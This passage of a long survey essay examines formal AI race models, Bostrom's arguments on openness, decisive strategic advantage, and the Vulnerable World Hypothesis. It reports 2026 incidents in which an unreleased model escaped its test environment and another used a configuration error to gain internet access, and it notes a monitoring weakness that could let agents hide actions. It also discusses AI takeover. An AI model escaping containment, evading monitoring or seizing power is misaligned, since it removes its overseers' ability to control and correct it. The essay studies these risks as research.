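Stafford was a research scholar at GovAI, Trager is a political scientist then at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Dafoe founded GovAI's predecessor at FHI. They presented the work at FHI, GovAI and the 2021 meeting of the American Political Science Association. The draft reads like an IR article, defining enmity from the literature on rivalry and drawing examples from nuclear command. It asks readers not to cite it, but some have. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a preprint from September 2026, still refers to the November 2022 version, which suggests that no journal version had appeared.

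### How much luck decides

Emery-Xu and colleagues stay much closer to the original. Two states, instead of n teams, compete to build a dangerous military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI. Capability, safety and enmity work as before, but a lead no longer guarantees victory. State i wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k_i − k_j))),

where k is a state's score (capability minus safety) and m is decisiveness, which is infinite in the 2016 model.

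The effect is easiest to see with two states that know they are exactly equal. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Each unit of that chance is worth es, as in the 2016 model, and the cost is ε/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway. Gain and loss balance at

s = 2/(em), up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity of 0.9, equal states choose a safety level of 0.22 when m is 10 and 0.44 when m is 5. Once m falls to about 2.2, they take every precaution. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, equal teams take no precautions at any enmity above zero.

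This is why the article agrees with the 2016 model about public information only when decisiveness and enmity are high. Luck quickly makes close races safer, but when capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states taking risks because they can't see how capable their rivals are. A little luck barely changes these states' odds, so they keep taking risks.

The article's main illustration uses an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44. These settings happen to be almost exactly where the risks in the two cases cross in the original model, whose formulas give 49.5% for both. So the extra danger that Emery-Xu and colleagues find from public information when decisiveness is above 6 must shrink to almost nothing as decisiveness becomes very large.

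(Anyone reusing the article should also check its condition for public information to be riskier at infinite decisiveness, which it prints as μ > ((1 + e)³ + e²)/(3e). The cube looks like a slip. For μ above 1 + e, the 2016 formulas give a square, and a threshold of 5/3 at e = 0.5, where the printed version gives about 2.4.)

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, so risk should rise as a technology gets closer and the path to it becomes clearer. The results can also change a lot if the loser can cause disasters too. In the no-information case with e = 1, if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each side chooses half the safety level it otherwise would, provided that level was below 1.

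### What the article adds from international relations

Emery-Xu and colleagues present the model as a contribution to the study of arms races. They use the political scientist Samuel Huntington's 1958 distinction between quantitative races, in which states build more of the weapons they already have, and qualitative races, in which they develop new ones. In models of quantitative races, better information about a rival tends to reduce risk. The finding that it can increase risk in a qualitative race gives international relations scholars a reason to care about a result that AI researchers had discussed only as a problem for AI.

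They also argue against using James Fearon's 1995 bargaining model of war, a standard model in international relations. It treats conflict as a failure to agree on how to divide something, which they say makes little sense when the winner may gain power so suddenly that nothing is left to divide.

Other additions are closer to restating existing ideas in the model's terms. Enmity now covers both existing rivalry and the harm that a rival's new weapon would do to a state's security, which is why the United States would presumably have worried less about a British atomic bomb than a German one. The model represents regime type by how bad a state considers a disaster to be. If democracies mind disasters more, they choose more safety, but less when competing against an autocracy than against another democracy.

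The article then sorts four historical cases by how large the gap was and whether rivals knew about it.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| Capabilities known | High risk: the space race | Low risk: states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The missile race is the most interesting of these, but it fits the model only in part. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force thought it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Up to that point, it had acted as the model predicts for a state that wrongly thinks it is weak. But it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so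 nearly all of the build-up came after it had corrected its mistake.

A more general problem is that the cases mostly show how fast or how much states built, whereas risk in the model means the chance of an accident caused by poor precautions. The authors concede in a footnote that the space race was probably less dangerous than many others.

Their account of the atomic bomb is closer to the model. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates converged, the United States spent heavily on the project and eventually went ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. That is consistent with rising decisiveness, but the war was also becoming more urgent. According to another footnote, the project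 went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, so fear of losing the race cannot explain all of the risk-taking.

### From GovAI's website to the Journal of Conflict Resolution

The presentation changed considerably from an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), which GovAI hosted and which is dated June 2022. The draft referred to "firms or states" building transformative AI. It cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on technology races, his openness article on the control and political problems, and *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on existential risk.

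Emery-Xu and colleagues' manuscript of 26 August 2023 already had the paper's present title and was about military technology. The journal published the article online on 17 November 2023 and later in volume 68, issue 10, dated 2024 (pages 2019–2047), so both years appear in citations. In the published version, AI is one example alongside biological weapons. The references no longer include any of those three works by Bostrom, and "existential" risks have become "substantial global risks". The article also has a section on the historical cases and another on regime type, neither of which was listed in the draft's introduction.

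The published article still discusses "Racing to the Precipice" because its own model depends on that paper. The draft discussed the paper for several pages and called two of its assumptions extreme. The published version is shorter. It objects to the "strong assumption" that the highest performer always wins, compares results, and proves that its own equilibrium matches the earlier paper's when decisiveness is infinite. It also describes the competitors in "Racing to the Precipice" as states, which they need not be. Its account of Naudé and Dimitri is less reliable. It calls their all-pay contest an evolutionary model and does not cite Han and colleagues' model, which is evolutionary.

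The core of the model stayed largely intact across the drafts while the framing around it changed. The journal may have made the authors drop Bostrom and add the Cold War. Emery-Xu's website recorded that the journal had asked for revisions, and the article thanks two anonymous reviewers. But it also thanks audiences at three conferences, the reviews are not public, and the authors may have decided for themselves what IR readers would want.

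None of the authors gives FHI or GovAI as an affiliation. Emery-Xu was in UCLA's economics department, Andrew Park had moved from there to Uber, and Trager worked at UCLA and at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. But they had close links to the institute's circle, so this was not a case of IR scholars finding the 2016 paper on their own. GovAI hosted the draft, Trager was writing with Dafoe, and the references include an unpublished paper on the same safety trade-off by Trager, Dafoe, Emery-Xu and others. Open Philanthropy, which had given FHI millions, helped to fund the work.

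GovAI's researchers also studied agreements, which these race models largely leave out. Stafford and Trager (2022) considered the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible pattern for future technology races. Under that bargain, nuclear powers share civilian technology with states that promise not to build weapons.

### Models since 2025

The newer formal models circulate mainly as preprints and working papers, and they disagree on whether countries are bound to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats deployment as an option that a competitor can exercise at any time. It describes racing for a decisive strategic advantage as the only rational strategy, even under existential risk, but it also argues that well-designed private liability would deter unsafe deployment.

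*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium rather than a race. Its model clearly descends from the 2016 one, since safety reduces capability and a "winner's advantage" between 0 and 1 plays much the same role as enmity. But the countries can only pause completely or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. That may be closer to how governments decide, though it rules out the gradual erosion of safety that worried Armstrong and colleagues.

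Economists are now applying their own literature on patent races to the subject. *Racing to Ruin* shows that when firms cannot properly observe whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition. The National Bureau of Economic Research has released "The AGI Race and Existential Risk" by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn as an unrefereed working paper.

None of these papers is an example of a formal AI race model published in a refereed IR, economics or political science journal in 2025 or 2026, though one may well exist. Leading economics journals do accept formal work on the dangers of AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* lists two 2024 articles from *American Economic Review: Insights*, one on regulating transformative technologies and one on weighing growth against existential risk, but neither is mainly about a race.

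## The openness analysis in Global Policy

The race models take as given what teams know about one another. In "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development", Bostrom asked how much developers should publish. He concluded that publishing more is probably good in the near future but could be dangerous when superintelligence is close, because the leading developer might have too little time to make its system safe. He called his conclusions tentative and argued in prose, apart from one small model in an endnote.

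Unless he specified otherwise, Bostrom used "openness" to mean promptly releasing all relevant source code and freely publishing algorithms and ideas. But a developer can be open in some ways and closed in others, for example by publishing its safety methods and keeping its code secret. Openness also varies by degree. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already presenting their research at conferences and releasing some code. He suggested that a lab could go further by leaving webcams and microphones running so that outsiders could follow its research conversations and management meetings.

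### The short and medium term

Bostrom begins with two questions: whether openness speeds up AI, and whether faster AI is a good thing.

In the short term, openness helps existing techniques spread. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so releasing it lets more people use it. Bostrom expected more openness to have only a small effect because so much AI research was already public.

Over a period long enough for new research, incentives matter too. A company that can't keep its discoveries to itself may not earn enough from them to pay for the research. This idea goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that monopolies make today's products more expensive but their profits help to fund better ones.

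Companies would still have some reasons to invest in research that rivals can copy. Doing original research helps their staff keep up with research done elsewhere. Copying takes time, so an inventor gets a head start. If a mining company finds a way to reach its own difficult ore, it profits even if its rivals copy the method. Talented researchers want to publish, which makes it harder for secretive companies to hire them. Openness also reduces duplicated work and the cost of dealing with patents.

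The overall effect of openness on the speed of progress depends partly on who decides. If a law or professional norm makes every developer publish more, investment might fall, and Bostrom could not say whether progress would speed up or slow down. If a single lab publishes more than is profitable, progress probably speeds up, because its rivals keep most of their incentive to invest. There could be exceptions even then, and he cites a 2003 growth model by Saint-Paul in which free innovation by a philanthropist can crowd out so much commercial research that growth falls.

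Bostrom was more confident that faster AI progress would be good in the short and medium term than in the long term. Road accidents were killing about 1.2 million people a year, and self-driving vehicles might eventually prevent most of those deaths. He weighed such benefits against autonomous weapons, surveillance, job losses and failures in complex systems. Developers could keep weapons code secret, but basic research has too many uses to sort into safe and dangerous kinds.

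He judges the benefits to be larger mostly by extrapolating from earlier technology, which made people much richer even though it badly hurt some workers. This extrapolation would be less reliable if AI replaced human labour far more completely than earlier machines did.

### Faster development

Bostrom judges the long-term effects of openness by whether they help with the control problem and the political problem. He considers three ways openness could matter, the first being that it could make AI arrive sooner.

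Whether earlier superintelligence is desirable depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if superintelligence could greatly extend life, anyone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want it early. For someone who gives future generations equal weight, a delay of a few years matters much less than the risk of an existential catastrophe.

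Faster progress also leaves less time to solve the control problem. Safety researchers would probably publish most of their work anyway, so extra openness would help them less than it would help capability researchers. But an earlier superintelligence might prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Bostrom is uncertain which effect is larger, and he gives both little weight because he expects a little more openness to speed up progress only modestly.

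### A closer race

Most of the case against openness depends on the second pathway. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can stay close to the leader.

A small lead could make it impossible for the leading developer to pause. Suppose a developer has a working AI but needs another six months to design, install and test its controls. It can do the work and still be first if it leads by a year, but if it leads by only two months, it will fall behind, and a less careful rival may get to decide what happens next. Developers could avoid this by doing the safety work earlier, but Bostrom worries that some of it may depend on the details of the nearly finished system.

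The number of competitors also matters. If each has a 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three competitors and 65% with ten. A larger group would also find it harder to agree to wait.

A close race could also rule out controls that make an AI slower or less capable. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer with a narrow lead could not use it without losing that lead. A developer far ahead could accept the handicap for a while and use the time to find better controls or organise an agreement to prevent the launch of unsafe versions.

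All this assumes that the leader would use its lead for safety. In the race model, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities chooses more safety when it is further ahead, which gives this assumption some support. But a careless leader could waste any lead, and in that case helping its rivals catch up might do some good.

The political effects are more mixed. A closer race makes any one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, which Elon Musk gave as one of his reasons for starting OpenAI. Bostrom accepts that this could be important, depending on who would otherwise be in control.

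It also makes a singleton less likely, which he thinks could be catastrophic. A singleton can be democratic, so someone can oppose rule by a small group and still want the world to have one. Without it, the world would be in danger if some future technology strongly favoured attack over defence. If anyone could cheaply engineer a microbe against which there was no affordable protection, one of many independent actors would eventually release it, whether by accident, for blackmail or in a war. (Security studies scholars have long debated the balance between offence and defence, but he cites none of them.)

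He also worries about the welfare of conscious digital workers, because their owners would have an incentive to keep copying them until each one earned only enough to cover its electricity and hardware. A country that outlawed such copying could lose the business to one that allowed it.

Bostrom concludes that the political effects of a closer race are probably negative for anyone trying to minimise existential risk. He is less sure that they are negative for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. A small share of an enormously rich future may be nearly as good for an individual as a large one, so such a person might accept more risk in return for a better chance of getting any share.

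### Large groups and lone inventors

It is less clear whether openness would help today's governments and large companies. If everyone had the algorithms, computing power would be the main source of advantage, and rich organisations can buy more of it. If developers kept their algorithms secret, a small company might find a crucial one and keep it to itself.

But secrecy also favours large groups, because each has to make all the necessary discoveries itself. Bostrom illustrates this with the model in note 14. Building an AI requires k key ideas, and each idea arrives independently at a rate of r per researcher-year. In y years, a lone researcher has any particular idea with probability

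p = 1 − e^(−ry),

and all k of them with probability p^k. If n researchers work together and share everything, the corresponding probability for each idea is

q = 1 − e^(−rny),

and they have all k with probability q^k. The group's chance of success is therefore (q/p)^k times the individual's.

The note gives no numerical example, but if r is 0.01, the period is ten years and the group has ten members, then p is about 0.095 and q is about 0.632.

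| Ideas needed (k) | Lone researcher succeeds | Group of ten succeeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | 44 |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | 293 |

If superintelligence takes several separate breakthroughs and everyone works in secret, a large group's advantage multiplies with each breakthrough needed, so the winner is very likely to be a large company or a national project.

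(With one idea, the ratio is below ten because the formula counts anyone who has the idea within ten years, even if someone else had it first. The group is exactly ten times as likely as the individual to have it first.)

In open development, everyone adds to the same stock of ideas, and whoever contributes the last one can win. If the lone researcher and the group of ten pool their ideas, each of the 11 people is equally likely to contribute the last one. The group is then only ten times as likely to win as the individual, however many ideas are needed. When three ideas are needed, pooling raises the lone researcher's chance of winning within ten years from less than 0.1% to about 2.7%.

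Openness helps what Bostrom calls a "guy in a garage" if the last obstacle is an idea, but it helps the owners of large computers if the last obstacle is hardware. Bostrom did not know which obstacle would come last.

He also says the model is too simple to be realistic. Real teams duplicate work and fail to share some of what they know, so it probably exaggerates the advantage of size. The group's advantage also depends heavily on the deadline. With three ideas to find, it falls from a factor of 293 to about 4 when the deadline is extended from ten years to 100, because the lone researcher has time to find them all.

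### Wider engagement

The third pathway is that openness lets outsiders get involved. They could help make an AI safer, but Bostrom points out that they could also help make it more powerful, so the two effects might cancel out.

Bostrom gives two reasons why openness might help safety more than performance. Developers get less frequent feedback on how safe their systems are than on how well they perform, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety, and outsiders may correct those errors. Safety also benefits everyone, so people with no stake in the product have relatively more reason to work on safety. The second reason could reverse if the developer is unusually altruistic, because less conscientious outsiders might dilute its efforts. But most developers will probably believe they are unusually altruistic, even if they aren't.

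Openness about capabilities would help societies prepare and help governments see when to take control of a leading project. Openness about code would make such a takeover harder, because more people in more countries would have the technology.

Early openness might also become a norm or a promise that is hard to abandon. That could keep the race close, but it could also make it less dangerous, because developers that expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to cut corners. In the race model, this amounts to lower enmity.

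### Which kinds of openness

Bostrom reaches a separate verdict on each kind of openness.

| What the developer reveals | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, algorithms and science | Good early, possibly dangerous late | Spreads the benefits but brings competitors closer together |
| Data | Much the same as code | Often useful for only one application, and may raise privacy problems |
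| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good | Outsiders can help, provided they don't learn too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Helps society to prepare but may intensify the race |
| Values, goals and governance | Generally good | Builds trust and favours projects with widely shared aims |

Bostrom cites the race model as evidence that revealing capabilities is dangerous. In that model, public information about capabilities increases the danger only under some conditions, so the evidence against this kind of openness is weaker than his note suggests.

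Whether developers should publish code depends on how far away superintelligence is. If it is far away, rivals will probably learn today's discoveries before the final stage anyway, so a developer could publish now and stop when the danger becomes serious.

Rivals can't rely on a developer to keep sharing if it is free to stop. A binding promise to share would reassure them, but it would also prevent the developer from stopping when secrecy became important for safety. No policy fully provides both the reassurance and the freedom to stop. Bostrom thinks that even people who oppose openness later may reasonably favour it early, when its drawbacks are smaller. He adds in a note that if opening up is easier than becoming closed, there is also a case for starting closed.

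Bostrom suggests other ways to give competitors a stake in each other's success, such as cross-ownership of shares, joint research ventures and pledges of collaboration. These look more promising than a commitment to publish everything, because a company that owns part of a rival benefits from the rival's success whether or not the rival releases its code.

In *Clopen AI*, a reply on the Future of Life Institute's website, Krakovna (2016) called for finer distinctions between the things a developer might share. She argued that papers and data are less dangerous to share than code because it is hard to rebuild a system from them. A developer could also publish the code that defines an AI's objective, so that the public could check what the AI was aiming for, and withhold the code that pursues that objective. Publishing that code would reveal less about a modern language model, which learns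 much of its behaviour from examples. Krakovna also warned that it would be difficult to check how much a company was really sharing.

### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

Supporters of openness can argue that a close race would help solve the control problem. Many AIs of similar ability would exist, so if one escaped control, the others could stop it from doing extreme damage.

Bostrom gives several replies. The other AIs might not act in humanity's interests, just as competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them. If developers all used the same published code, their AIs might share the same flaw. AIs could also interact in unexpected ways, as simple trading programs did in the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010. And if several AIs were safer than one, a single developer could build them all and make sure they were evenly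 matched.

The last reply is the weakest, because a single developer would have little reason to give some of its AIs goals that differed from its own, whereas rival developers would naturally give their AIs different goals. Bostrom imagines such AIs competing for human customers, much as companies do, and asks who would make them obey the law. Without a strong enough state, people might have to seek protection from stronger powers, as the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe did.

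These are good reasons not to rely on a balance between AIs, but they do not show that a single dominant AI would be safer. If its controls failed, nothing would be left to stop it. The stronger argument against openness is still that a lead gives a careful developer time, and this holds only if secrecy can produce a lead.

### The gap between open and closed models

By 2026 there was some evidence on how large such a lead might be, mostly from comparing closed models with *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

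Open weights only partly match the openness discussed in the article. They give outsiders a finished system, which is more useful than a research paper, but often not the data and methods needed to build it. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that Mozilla, a non-profit that advocates open models, counted 16 notable open releases, none of which included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

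Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had earlier estimated the gap at three months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that several leading open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December. The gap is larger in some fields, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. These comparisons use public releases, and Raschka notes that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

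On these figures, a leader that paused for six months would probably lose most or all of its lead over models anyone can download. That supports the worry about pausing, although the gap might close more slowly during a pause if open developers depend on copying the leader. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that the White House has accused Chinese companies of training models on others' outputs without permission.

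Secrecy would not have given the leader much more time, because its closed rivals were even closer. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with Google's newest model and another from Anthropic tied just behind them. Years of published research may have helped these companies catch up, but by then the race was close even without open-weight models.

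The evidence on computing power fits the article better. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips. Most people who download it can't run it. As Bostrom expected, making a model free shifts the advantage to those with the hardware.

Companies have also changed how openly they release their models. @IT describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 openly, kept GPT-3 closed and later released gpt-oss with open weights, while Meta moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark. A rival would have been unwise to treat either company's early openness as a promise to share superintelligence.

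### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026 despite this competition. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the company used the break to strengthen its defences, had teams of AI agents try to break out of them, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

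Some pauses are therefore possible even in a close race. But 11 days is much shorter than the six months in Bostrom's example, and a company can make up a delay that short. His argument also concerns the last stage before superintelligence, when losing the lead might mean losing all influence over what follows. OpenAI was responding to incidents that had already happened, and it could reasonably expect to remain a leading developer afterwards. The pauses are weak evidence about whether a company would stop for half a year with much more at stake.

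The same events are better evidence for the third pathway. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The reviewers found these problems without OpenAI making its code public, which is close to the partial openness Bostrom recommended. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

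## Decisive advantage in Superintelligence and Global Policy

The openness article is mainly about the dangers of a close race. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) had already examined the opposite outcome, in which one project gets far enough ahead to take over the world. One chapter covers whether the leading project would gain such a "decisive strategic advantage" and what it would do with it. Only parts of that argument reached journals. The openness article mentions decisive strategic advantage in passing and gives some reasons for wanting a singleton. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom asks whether civilisation could survive its own inventions without something close to a singleton.

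### How a lead becomes decisive

Whether one project gains a decisive advantage depends mainly on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which Bostrom calls the *takeoff*, and on how far the leading project is ahead of the next. A project with a six-month lead would finish a three-week takeoff before its nearest rival had started. If the takeoff lasted 20 years, the same lead would leave several projects advancing together, and none might ever get far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

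Bostrom expresses the speed of the takeoff as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Human programmers supply the effort at first. Once the AI does much of the work, each improvement increases the effort available for the next, so progress accelerates unless improvements become harder to find just as quickly.

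The faster capability grows, the larger the advantage from a given lead. If capability doubles every d months, a leader who is g months ahead is 2^(g/d) times as capable as its rival. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

Governments could intervene before the leading project gained a decisive advantage. Bostrom expected intelligence agencies to start watching AI projects once prestigious scientists believed that superintelligence might be close, and he thought a government might promptly nationalise a promising one. He also thought AI research would be hard to monitor because it needed only a personal computer. This is no longer true of the leading projects, which depend on large data centres.

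Even so, governments might react too late, because officials dismiss the subject as hype or political leaders ignore good intelligence. To get the Manhattan Project started, Leó Szilárd had to persuade Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt stayed sceptical even when the project had reached full scale.

Countries could avoid a race by developing superintelligence together, but each might fear that its partners would use the shared results in their own secret projects. At the 1986 Reykjavík summit, Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows.

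### From advantage to singleton

An organisation that could dominate the world might choose not to. Bostrom's main example, which he calls only vaguely analogous, is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching a first strike to preserve it. In 1946 the United States instead proposed the Baruch plan, under which an international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology, and the great powers would have given up their Security Council vetoes on nuclear weapons. Stalin refused because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet bloc.

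The American atomic monopoly may not have been decisive. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group discussion of the chapter on LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities to atomic bombs might not have crippled it.

Bostrom lists several things that restrain people who hold a decisive advantage. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much, even though the gamble breaks even on average. Some people follow moral rules whatever the consequences, and many know that revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on, which gives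 them all a reason to leave the existing rules alone.

A superintelligent AI might have none of these inhibitions. It might value each extra unit of resources as much as the last, and it might predict the results of a takeover better than people could. As a single agent, it would have no fellow conspirators to fear. A larger technological lead would also make conquest easier and less harmful. Bostrom imagines a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to give up their weapons.

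The contrast is weaker if people stay in control of the AI, because they would still have their own inhibitions. Even then, AI could remove one of these. Bostrom and colleagues note that automated security and surveillance could help a regime stay in power without support from wider elites or the public, so a ruler would need fewer accomplices.

### Would rivals let it happen?

Most doubts about decisive advantage concern what everyone else would do in the meantime. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the LessWrong discussion that a very fast change in capability could produce such an advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another commenter had argued that a project would not need to outproduce the whole world economy, since controlling the right part of it, such as the main armies, could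 be enough. Christiano replied that if a team with a budget of $1 billion became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing everyone else's.

Balance-of-power theory gives international relations scholars a more general reason for doubt. The theory, whose best-known modern version is Kenneth Waltz's, predicts that states threatened by a much stronger one will arm themselves or form alliances against it. Kokotajlo (2019) describes the AI version of this objection in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a post for the research group AI Impacts. On this view, progress will be continuous, technology will spread through trade and theft, and coalitions will counterbalance the frontrunner. The leading states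 of the Industrial Revolution kept one another in check in this way.

Kokotajlo raised the objection in order to dispute it. If progress is fast enough, a constant lead in months can become a huge lead in capability without any sudden jump, as the arithmetic above shows. Alliances also take time to form, and combining several armies might not help much against a country with far better technology. Balancing is therefore a good reason to doubt that a lead would become decisive during a takeoff lasting decades, but a much weaker one if the takeoff lasts months.

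A rival that expects to fall permanently behind might also attack while it still can, which scholars call preventive war. Bostrom says that a powerful state unable to acquire a foreign project might destroy it, especially if the host country has no effective deterrent. The historical record is mixed. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme when it alone had nuclear weapons, but Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

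Nuclear weapons could protect a leading project from a preventive strike, but they would also protect rivals from the leader. An AI lead, however large, is not decisive as long as a rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The leader would have to disarm its rivals, defend against their missiles or win without fighting. The book's argument is only as strong as the case that superintelligence could do one of these quickly.

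### Dominance as a safety measure

The institute's next work to use the idea, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (2016), treated decisive advantage partly as a solution. In it, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn asked what governments and others should want from AI policy if superintelligence were coming. They retitled the paper twice before it became the Oxford University Press chapter of 2020. A case study for the REF, the UK's official assessment of university research, lists the chapter alongside *Superintelligence* and the openness article.

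Bostrom and colleagues avoid choosing between political ideologies by asking how superintelligence should change the priorities of people who disagree. If someone gives a goal such as economic equality a weight of X today, they ask what weight, f(X), that person should give it in the new circumstances. They call this a "vector field" approach because it shows the direction in which each starting position should move.

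Foreign aid is one of their examples. If a state became so rich that 0.1% of its GDP could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life, the difference between giving nothing and giving 0.1% would matter enormously, and the difference between 1% and 10% would matter much less. Even people who care little about foreign aid today could therefore want a guarantee that the amount will not be zero.

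The recommendations fall into four groups.

| Group | What policy should achieve |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Safe and reasonably fast progress, little disruption, and drastic action if needed to prevent a catastrophe |
| Allocation | A share of the benefits for everyone exposed to the risk, some generosity, and no needless concentration of power |
| Population | No mistreatment of conscious digital minds, and limits on how fast they multiply |
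| Process | Wise, technically informed and fast decisions, with protection for principles such as consent and accountability |

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it could even be worth preferring a path that gives one actor a decisive strategic advantage, to use only if necessary. If the world were heading for a catastrophe that only extreme measures could prevent, they would want someone to be able to take those measures in time. These might include establishing a singleton, setting up intensive global surveillance or suppressing dangerous knowledge.

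"Superintelligence and Global Policy" warns that the first developer of superintelligence might use a decisive advantage to determine the whole future, an extreme case of the concentration of power it recommends avoiding. Its vector field approach gives reasons for and against allowing such an advantage without settling how much each should count. Much depends on whether anyone could trust the dominant actor to wait for a real emergency, and the paper's general principles do not answer that.

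*Notes on policy desiderata for superintelligent AI*, a LessWrong post, comments that the points about allocation and process would apply to any technological revolution. Bostrom and colleagues partly agree. For example, they argue that people exposed to a risk from AI should be compensated, and suggest extending the principle to other risky activities. They claim that such considerations would be unusually strong for superintelligence, which is compatible with the same considerations applying elsewhere.

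### The urn of inventions

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom asks when the world might need drastic action of this kind. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and some grey ones, which are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Technologies cannot be uninvented, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck.

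Suppose Szilárd had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Banning the research would probably have failed, because other scientists would eventually have made the same discovery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce, but nobody knew that in advance.

The hypothesis says that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three features:

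- States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to stop individuals and small groups from carrying out seriously illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

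In a note, Bostrom distinguishes this condition from anarchy in international relations. His version comes in degrees and also covers disorder within states. A well-run country where murders still happen is slightly anarchic in his sense.

Bostrom defined devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global GDP lasting more than a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15% or less. Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he thought preventing smaller catastrophes could outweigh reasonable objections to extreme measures.

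He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and people cause devastation by accident | A physics experiment converts the Earth into "strange matter" |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb |
| 2a | Powerful actors have incentives to cause devastation | A nuclear power can safely strike first |
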